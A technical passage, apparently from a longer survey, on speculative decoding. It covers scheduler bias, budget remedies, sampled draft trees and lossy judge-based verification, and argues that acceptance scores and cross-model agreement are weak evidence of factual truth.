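| A | 0.9 | 0.72 | 2.52 × 0.45 = 1.134 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.8 × 0.45 = 0.81 | 0 |

A scheduler that searches all three lengths submits the draft if it begins with A and submits nothing if it begins with B. The target model always accepts A, because p(A) is greater than q(A). When the draft begins with B, the target model draws a token from p, which is A 70% of the time. The first output token is therefore A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, instead of the 0.7 it has under p.

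Ordinary verification would accept a drafted B with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so B would come out 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the time. With the fresh draw, B comes out only half as often, 0.15 of the time. If the scheduler instead submitted only drafts that begin with B, the output would be (0.55, 0.45). If a coin flip decided whether to submit, the output would be exactly (0.7, 0.3), because the flip doesn't depend on the token.

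Better scores wouldn't fix this. The first score is exactly right, and the second could be right in both cases too.

The bias can arise only if the throughput curve falls and then rises again. If the curve had a single peak for every possible draft, a full search would choose the same length as a search that stopped at the first drop. Real servers have such dips because of the fixed batch sizes described earlier. The size of the bias on ordinary traffic is unknown.

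### Two remedies

DSpark's basic algorithm stops as soon as adding a token fails to raise the expected throughput. In the example, adding the first token would lower it from 1.0 to 0.9, so the algorithm stops before using the second score. It submits nothing whether the drafter drew A or B, so the target model draws the token from p. Decoding is slower than it could be, because the scheduler stops before reaching the option with an expected throughput of 1.134.

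DeepSeek's production scheduler searches the whole list but sets K, the total number of drafted tokens to verify, from scores produced two steps earlier. The lag was needed anyway because the serving software prepares the next batch while the GPU is still running the current one, so it must fix the batch size before the newest scores exist. Because the old scores predate the current draft, K can't depend on the draft's tokens. The current scores then decide which K tokens to verify.

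LMSYS adopted the same two-step lag in SGLang, while vLLM describes its lag as one step. The difference may only be in how each counts the steps. Ranjan and Venkitesh, who built on vLLM, say the budget uses scores from two steps back, one step older than the scores used to assign the slots.

Ranjan and Venkitesh also estimated how much the lag reduces throughput. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, their combination of DSpark and copied drafts lost 2.3% to 2.6% of its predicted throughput with four simultaneous requests, but at most 0.30% with 128 on a code-editing benchmark. Errors for different requests are independent and partly cancel, so the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests. DSpark alone should lose less because its expected number of accepted tokens changes less abruptly from one step to the next.

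### Why current scores can fill a fixed budget

Once K is fixed, the scheduler can safely rank tokens by their current survival estimates, even though these depend on the current draft. The token at position j affects only the scores at later positions of the same request. The survival estimates at those positions equal S(j) multiplied by further scores, none above 1, so they can't exceed S(j). The token drawn at position j therefore doesn't affect which positions rank ahead of j or whether j makes the top K.

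Suppose two requests share two slots, and the first position has a survival estimate of 0.8 in request 1 and 0.7 in request 2. If request 1's first token leads to a second score of 0.9, the survival estimate for request 1's second position is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and request 1 gets both slots. If the second score is 0.5, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and request 2 gets the other slot. Request 1's first position gets a slot either way. The token there affects whether request 2 gets a slot, but this is harmless because the drafter draws tokens for the two requests independently.

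A scheduler could make the same selection one slot at a time. It would give a slot to the highest-ranked position, only then look at the token there, use that token to compute the next position's survival, and repeat until the slots ran out. A token therefore couldn't affect whether its own position got a slot.

In DSpark's counterexample, a fixed budget of one token would always go to the first position, and the output distribution would be (0.7, 0.3). The bias came from switching the budget between 0 and 2 depending on the token.

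The argument needs several assumptions:

- The budget must not depend on the current draft. It can come from older scores, the server's load or a fixed setting. A full search over current scores brings the counterexample back.
- A position's score must not use the token drawn there. DSpark's head meets this requirement, but the drafter's probability for the drawn token doesn't.
- Survival estimates must never rise along a draft. Sequential Temperature Scaling preserves this because its corrected scores stay between 0 and 1. A correction applied separately to each survival estimate might not.
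- Ties must go to the earlier position. If a score rounds to exactly 1, two neighboring positions have the same survival estimate, and a careless sort could put the later one first. The earlier position could then lose the last slot because of its own token.

AdaSpark has a suitable rule for ties. Liu and colleagues number the candidates so that each parent comes before its children, and they break ties in favor of the lower number. They do this so that the selected candidates always form a connected tree, but the rule would also close this gap in sampled chains. Ties between requests need a rule that ignores the current tokens, such as the requests' order of arrival.

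### SpecDec++ scores a token it has already committed to checking

The head in SpecDec++ receives the token it scores, but this is not a violation, because each score arrives one step late, as described earlier, and the algorithm that Huang and colleagues published submits both the scored token and the one drawn after it to the target model. A low score can only prevent drafting at later positions, where no token exists yet. Drafting also stops when the drafter produces the end-of-text token, but the target model still checks that token.

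Dropping every drafted token that scored below 0.7 would break this. With p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.5, 0.5), a perfect head would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.6. The software would submit every A and drop every B, and the output would again be (0.85, 0.15), this time with a head that makes no errors.

### Drafts without randomness

If the drafter always proposes its most probable token, the text so far determines the whole draft and every score computed from it, so no random draw can influence the scheduling decision. The target model can still sample, and then accepts a proposed token x with probability p(x). *D-Loop* (2026) uses deterministic drafts at temperatures 0 and 1 and shows that choosing among the drafts leaves the target model's distribution unchanged.

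Ranjan and Venkitesh rely on this in Hybrid Spark, which chooses between DSpark's draft and a copied one for each request. The choice depends on DSpark's tokens, so it could bias the output if those tokens are sampled. They therefore use this selection rule with greedy drafting, and offer two simpler rules that are also safe with sampled drafts. One uses the copied draft whenever there is a match. The other submits DSpark's draft unchanged and adds copied tokens only if the copied draft begins with all of DSpark's tokens.

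Greedy drafting can lower acceptance. In the earlier three-token example, the target model accepts the drafter's top token 50% of the time and a sampled token 80% of the time. In Hybrid Spark's tests at temperature 1, the effect on speed depended on the text. On code editing, the original rule with greedy drafting was the fastest safe choice in three of four tests, and in all four it was 2.5% to 8.2% faster than the better of the two simpler rules with sampled drafts. On chat with four simultaneous requests, it was 4.3% slower than DSpark with sampled drafts.

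### Sampled trees

Draft trees need more care because the target model may check several alternatives at the same position. *D3Tree* (2026) prunes draft trees and explicitly doesn't assume that DSpark's guarantee for sampling carries over to them.

The ratio rule corrects for tokens drawn from q, so it can give the wrong output distribution if the tree is filled with the drafter's top few tokens and the rule is applied to each in turn. Suppose p and q are both (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over tokens a, b and c. The first candidate is always a, and its ratio is 1, so the target model always accepts it. The output is then always a, when it should be a only half the time, even though the drafter matches the target model exactly.

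*TreeSpark* instead draws the alternatives without replacement:

1. It draws the first alternative from q.
2. It removes that token, scales the remaining probabilities up to sum to 1, and draws the next alternative from the result.
3. The verifier considers the alternatives in the order they were drawn. It accepts each with the usual ratio, using the reduced q from which that token came.
4. After a rejection, it subtracts that reduced q from the current p, sets negative values to zero and rescales. The result serves as p for the next alternative.

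If it rejects every alternative, it draws a token from what remains of p.

In the three-token example, q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and p = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The first draw has a 0.1 chance of being a and getting rejected, and the same chance of being b and getting rejected. Either rejection leaves only c in the residual. A second alternative is c with probability 0.25 if a was rejected and 0.143 if b was, so trying it raises the chance of accepting a drafted token from 0.80 to about 0.84. The output still follows p.

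The tree's shape may depend on tokens already drawn, but the system must commit to each new slot before drawing its token. It must not discard or reorder tokens after drawing them. TreeSpark therefore ranks an empty slot by the probability of the most likely unused token, and keeps whatever token it then draws, even an unlikely one.

A test at one position where the target model was very uncertain compared the methods over 300 trials:

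| Method | Total variation distance from p |
|---|---|
| Top candidates chosen deterministically | 0.462 |
| TreeSpark's sampled tree | 0.047 |
| Sampling directly from the target model | 0.066 |

With deterministic candidates, a token that should have appeared 34.4% of the time appeared 6% of the time. Direct sampling also has a nonzero distance because 300 draws never match a distribution exactly, so TreeSpark's lower distance doesn't mean it is more accurate. The test would catch a large bias but could easily miss one of a few percentage points, so the proof is stronger evidence.

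Removing each token once it is drawn also matters for speed. An early version that allowed repeats produced 2.10 tokens per target-model pass, counting the target model's own token, while a chain with the same budget produced 4.94.

### Rounding and testing

Even a correct scheduler can occasionally change the exact text. The number of tokens in a pass can affect which GPU routine runs and the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal candidates. *SpecPilot* (2026) examined the first point at which greedy outputs from speculative and ordinary decoding differed. The two competing tokens' log probabilities differed by at most 0.232, so one token was at most about 1.26 times as likely as the other.

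This makes a scheduling bug hard to find. Correct systems would fail a test that requires identical text, and a bug may not show up in benchmark accuracy. *SpecPilot* instead compares systems statistically, token by token, on the same text.

### Accepting tokens without checking them

Some systems use confidence to skip verification, so their output is no longer guaranteed to match the target model's. The confidence-only mode of *BitMTP* (2026) always keeps the first drafted token and keeps accepting more for as long as the drafter's probability stays above a threshold. A hybrid mode does this only when the confident run is long enough and otherwise verifies the draft. When verification is skipped, a wrong score can put a wrong token into the answer.

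In the EAGLE-3.1 measurements described earlier, the drafter's most confident group of tokens had a 95.6% acceptance rate. If a system kept 20 such tokens unchecked and errors were independent, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one differed from the target model's choice.

Other systems still run the target model but loosen the acceptance rule, as *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes, so even a perfect scheduler would not restore the target model's distribution. Loosening the rule can also cancel the gain in speed. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) tested such rules on twelve pairs of models. At their loosest settings, the rules accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per round on average but made the answers 1.54 times as long, mostly by extending the models' reasoning. A run with both averages would need about 15% more verification rounds than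 exact decoding.

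## Does a high acceptance score mean the text is right?

A high confidence score means that the target model will probably accept the drafted token, not that the text is true. A confidence head is trained to predict only acceptance, which is separate from both the drafter's certainty and the truth of the statement.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the drafter and the target model both give "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. Because the distributions are identical, the target model accepts whichever city the drafter draws when tokens are sampled, and a perfect confidence head gives a score of 1. If the drafter draws "Sydney", the acceptance probability is 1 even though the drafter gave the token a probability of only 0.6 and the answer is false.

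Under greedy decoding, a perfect head would score the first word of each draft like this:

| Drafted answer | Target model's answer | Score | Is the draft true? | Is the final answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | 1 | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | 0 | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | 0 | Yes | No |
| It is Canberra | Canberra | 0 | Yes | Yes |

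Even a confidence head that predicts acceptance perfectly gives a false answer the top score when the draft and target models share the error. It also gives a correct answer the bottom score when the target model would have worded it differently.

### Calibration for acceptance and calibration for truth

The head's training label depends only on p, q and the acceptance rule. If the head is perfectly calibrated, the target model accepts about 900 of every 1,000 tokens scored 0.9, but anywhere from none to all of those tokens could belong to true statements. Many tokens, such as "the", aren't true or false on their own. Even the chance that the target model accepts a whole sentence doesn't measure how likely the sentence is to be true.

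An acceptance score also depends on both the drafter and the target model. With exact verification, the finished text has the target model's error rate whichever drafter is used. A better drafter might therefore raise the average score from 0.6 to 0.9 without making the answers more accurate.

Acceptance also depends on the decoding rule. Suppose the target model gives its top token a probability of 0.45 and its second choice 0.40, and the drafter proposes the second choice, which it gave a probability of 0.5. Strict greedy decoding rejects the token, while sampling accepts it 80% of the time (0.40/0.5). Sharma also analyzes a relaxed rule that accepts any token with more than a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.8, the cutoff is 0.36 and the token always passes. The token's acceptance probability is therefore 0, 0.8 or 1 depending on the rule, but the rule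 doesn't affect whether the token is factually right.

### Good text that the target model rejects

Exact verification tests whether a token fits the target model's probabilities, so it can reject good text. *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis et al., 2025) demonstrated this with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the target model. When GPT-4o, a far stronger model than a normal drafter, wrote complete answers, an average of only about two tokens passed the greedy test before the first rejection. The target model also rejected many tokens in human-written Wikipedia summaries. Acceptance was slightly lower when the 405-billion-parameter model drafted for the 8-billion-parameter one than with the roles reversed, even though the drafts were better.

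They therefore trained a "judge" head to recognize acceptable tokens. It relies on how the target model reacts to mistakes. When they forced the 405-billion-parameter model to begin an answer with "The capital of France is Berlin", it went on to correct itself, which suggested that its internal state after reading a wrong token contains information about the error.

The training set had 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Several models wrote the answers, and the researchers marked the mistakes by hand. They gave mistaken tokens a label of 0, and gave a label of 1 to tokens in correct answers and to tokens before the mistake in wrong answers. Acceptable tokens outnumbered mistaken ones by about 20 to 1, so the loss gave mistakes extra weight. The head is a single weighted sum with about 16,400 weights, and training took less than 1.5 hours.

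During decoding, a token passes if the ordinary test accepts it or the judge scores it above 0.5. The judge can't replace a confidence head in a scheduler, because it needs the target model's internal state after that model has processed the token, and by then the verification pass has already run.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama drafter, the judge roughly tripled the number of accepted tokens. The speedups below are relative to ordinary decoding in an optimized inference program:

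| Target model | Verification | Accepted drafted tokens per round | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Standard | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Judge | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Standard | 6.3 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Judge | 19.7 | 3.9 |

Accuracy stayed close to the target model's on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A simpler rule, which accepted any of the target model's top few tokens, lost most of the target model's advantage over the drafter.

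With the judge, the output is no longer guaranteed to follow the target model's distribution, and the judge works less well on subjects missing from its training data. When Bachmann and colleagues removed the coding examples from that data, the system's score on a coding benchmark fell from 86.6% to 80.4%. The drafter alone scored 71.3%, so the system lost about 40% of the target model's advantage over the drafter. They also warn that the judge could accept unsafe text from the drafter that the target model would never have written, but they didn't investigate this risk thoroughly.

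### Does a head trained on correctness learn correctness?

Labeling mistakes by hand is slow, so a later method, AutoJudge, creates its labels automatically. *SelfJudge* (2025) says that AutoJudge replaces a token, regenerates the rest of the response, and labels the token acceptable if the final answer is unchanged. The label therefore measures whether replacing a token changes the original answer, which may itself be wrong.

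These labels are also unstable. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *JuDi* that only 25.4% of tokens stayed critical to the answer across four trials. They also found that AutoJudge's scores rose with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions, and that a fixed threshold on that divergence worked about as well as AutoJudge without training. On grade-school mathematics with a small Llama pair, decoding with the threshold was 1.18 times as fast as exact speculative decoding and 81.0% accurate. AutoJudge was 1.17 times as fast and 80.3% accurate, while exact speculative decoding was 82.5% accurate.

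A head trained on labels meant to mark correctness may therefore have learned mostly to measure how much the two models disagree. The tests covered only AutoJudge, which reads both models' internal states, so they don't show what the hand-labeled judge learned.

AutoJudge also transferred poorly from grade-school mathematics to harder mathematics and general knowledge. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* found that more training data on a subject doesn't necessarily fix this. With a judge trained on nine parts mathematics to one part code, the system solved 76.7% of the problems on a coding benchmark, compared with 57.9% for the reverse mixture. The mathematics-heavy judge also accepted fewer tokens per round (5.8 against 8.3), so it may have done better partly because it was stricter.

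#### Probes for true and false claims

Truth probes contrast more directly with confidence heads because their training labels record whether a claim is true. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) fitted such probes to 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They followed each claim with the question "Is this claim true?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe then classified the claim using the difference between the model's final internal states for the two answers.

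The researchers also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both models' probes had accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unseen datasets. Ordinary truth probes did better on familiar data, with an AUC of 0.90, without any training on shared errors. The researchers reset each probe's cutoff for unseen datasets to allow for shifts in its scores, so a probe score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing on one subject as on another, even if the ranking is still useful.

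Internal states can contain information about errors that token probabilities miss. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was far better than token log probabilities at predicting whether the model would detect its own mistake. Internal activations improved the prediction further and also predicted which mistakes the model could correct. A confidence head reads internal states too, but its training rewards the use of this information only where it helps predict acceptance.

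### Disagreement as a warning

When two models disagree, at least one of them may be wrong, so disagreement can help find errors without an answer key. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model write an answer and a second model read it in a single pass. They then computed the second model's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability it gives to the answer's tokens. If the second model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.16. If the last probability is 0.05 instead, the perplexity rises to 3.03.

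This is closely related to acceptance under sampling, which compares the same kind of probability with the drafter's own. The experiments used seven models, in pairs that included small writers with large readers and similar-sized models from different families. The table gives the average AUC for detecting wrong answers:

| Test | Writer's own uncertainty | Second model's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
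| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 0.595 | 0.727 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.584 | 0.623 |
| Trivia without supporting text | 0.779 | 0.750 |

The second model helped most on multiple-choice questions, where the models writing the answers were often confidently wrong. It helped much less on mathematics, where an answer contains many tokens and only a few may be wrong. Another method has the second model write its own answer and checks whether the two answers match. This gave an AUC of 0.898 on mathematics in a comparison limited to pairs with clearly different accuracy, but it takes much more computation than having the second model read the original answer.

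Gorbett and Jana also used perplexity to decide which questions to send to the stronger model. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this recovered, averaged over every possible share of questions sent. Perplexity scored 0.803 on multiple-choice questions and 0.628 on mathematics, compared with 0.546 and 0.583 for the writer's own uncertainty. The paper describes random routing as scoring 0, but by its formula random routing would score 0.5, so the writer's own uncertainty was barely better than chance on multiple-choice questions.

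Checking a model's answer by its perplexity under a second model can fail when both models have the same gaps in their knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, this method had an AUC of 0.42, worse than chance, while the answering model's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.847. A correct answer can also have high perplexity because of its wording, just as verification can reject a good paraphrase.

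### Errors that both models share

Speculative decoding can measure how much the drafter and target model disagree without extra computation, because the target model already computes its probability for each token it checks. The target model replaces the tokens it rejects before the user sees the answer, so this disagreement helps find errors in the answer only if it predicts the target model's own mistakes.

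That depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, then

share of cases where both are wrong = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues use this identity to separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. In one of their examples, the error rates are 10% and 5%. Both models are then wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time at most. Applying these rates to yes-or-no questions, with the drafter as the less accurate model, gives:

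| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Highest possible correlation (0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| Target model is wrong when they agree | 0.6% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Target model is wrong when they disagree | 32% | 25% | 0% |
| Target model's errors that agreement hides | 10% | 49% | 100% |

The more errors the drafter and target model share, the more often they agree, but the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the answer is right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, disagreement is still a useful warning, because the target model is about nine times as likely to be wrong when the drafter disagrees as when it agrees. However, the drafter would agree with nearly half of the target model's errors.

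Measured correlations suggest that this middle case is realistic. Across the model pairs that Gorbett and colleagues studied, the average correlation on false claims was 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28 for one type of probe. With probes, disagreement between the two models exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their answers were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes.

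Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. For example, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" can't both be true. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. On the same three datasets, this check proved that at least 2% to 11% of jointly accepted claims were false. It can't detect an error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

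Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

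Choosing a drafter from another model family might help a little. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Shared errors are probably more common in speculative decoding than in these comparisons, although neither study tested a drafter built for a particular target model. Training a drafter on its target model's own text, as DSpark does, rewards it for reproducing that model's choices, including its errors.

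### Training for speed can damage confidence

Training a model to generate text faster can also make the drafter's own probabilities less reliable. The clearest measurements come from diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and predict many positions at once. Over several rounds, they commit to the tokens with the highest confidence. No separate target model checks these tokens, so overconfidence can put mistakes directly into the answer.

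In *Learning When to Commit*, Myrzakhan and Shen (2026) compared a base model with three accelerated versions on 250 grade-school math problems. They recorded the top prediction at every masked position in every round. Their method, dSpark, is unrelated to DeepSeek's DSpark.

| Model | ECE | Wrong predictions made with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of predictions made with at least 90% confidence |
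|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.6% | 2.5% | 97.6% |
| dParallel | 19.2% | 21.7% | 81.7% |
| d3LLM | 20.4% | 22.9% | 82.2% |
| dSpark | 8.2% | 15.5% | 90.8% |

Predictions that dParallel and d3LLM made with 80% to 90% confidence were right only about half the time. Acceleration harmed their final answers much less. With LLaDA, one of the two base models in the study, accuracy on the full mathematics benchmark was 78.8% before acceleration, 75.6% with dParallel and 74.2% with d3LLM. Testing only the final answers could therefore miss most of the damage to confidence.

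All three accelerated models learned to commit to several tokens per pass. dSpark's training raises confidence where the model's prediction is already correct. On responses that ended in a wrong answer, it trains the model to keep its probabilities close to the base model's. With LLaDA, dSpark kept the base model's accuracy while generating about ten tokens per pass. Removing the constraint on wrong responses lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 74.2%, but Myrzakhan and Shen don't report how this affected calibration.

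In this test, a prediction appears to count as correct if it matches the reference token, so even the base model's low ECE doesn't measure truthfulness. For speculative decoding, the results matter most in the systems described earlier that keep confident tokens without checking them.
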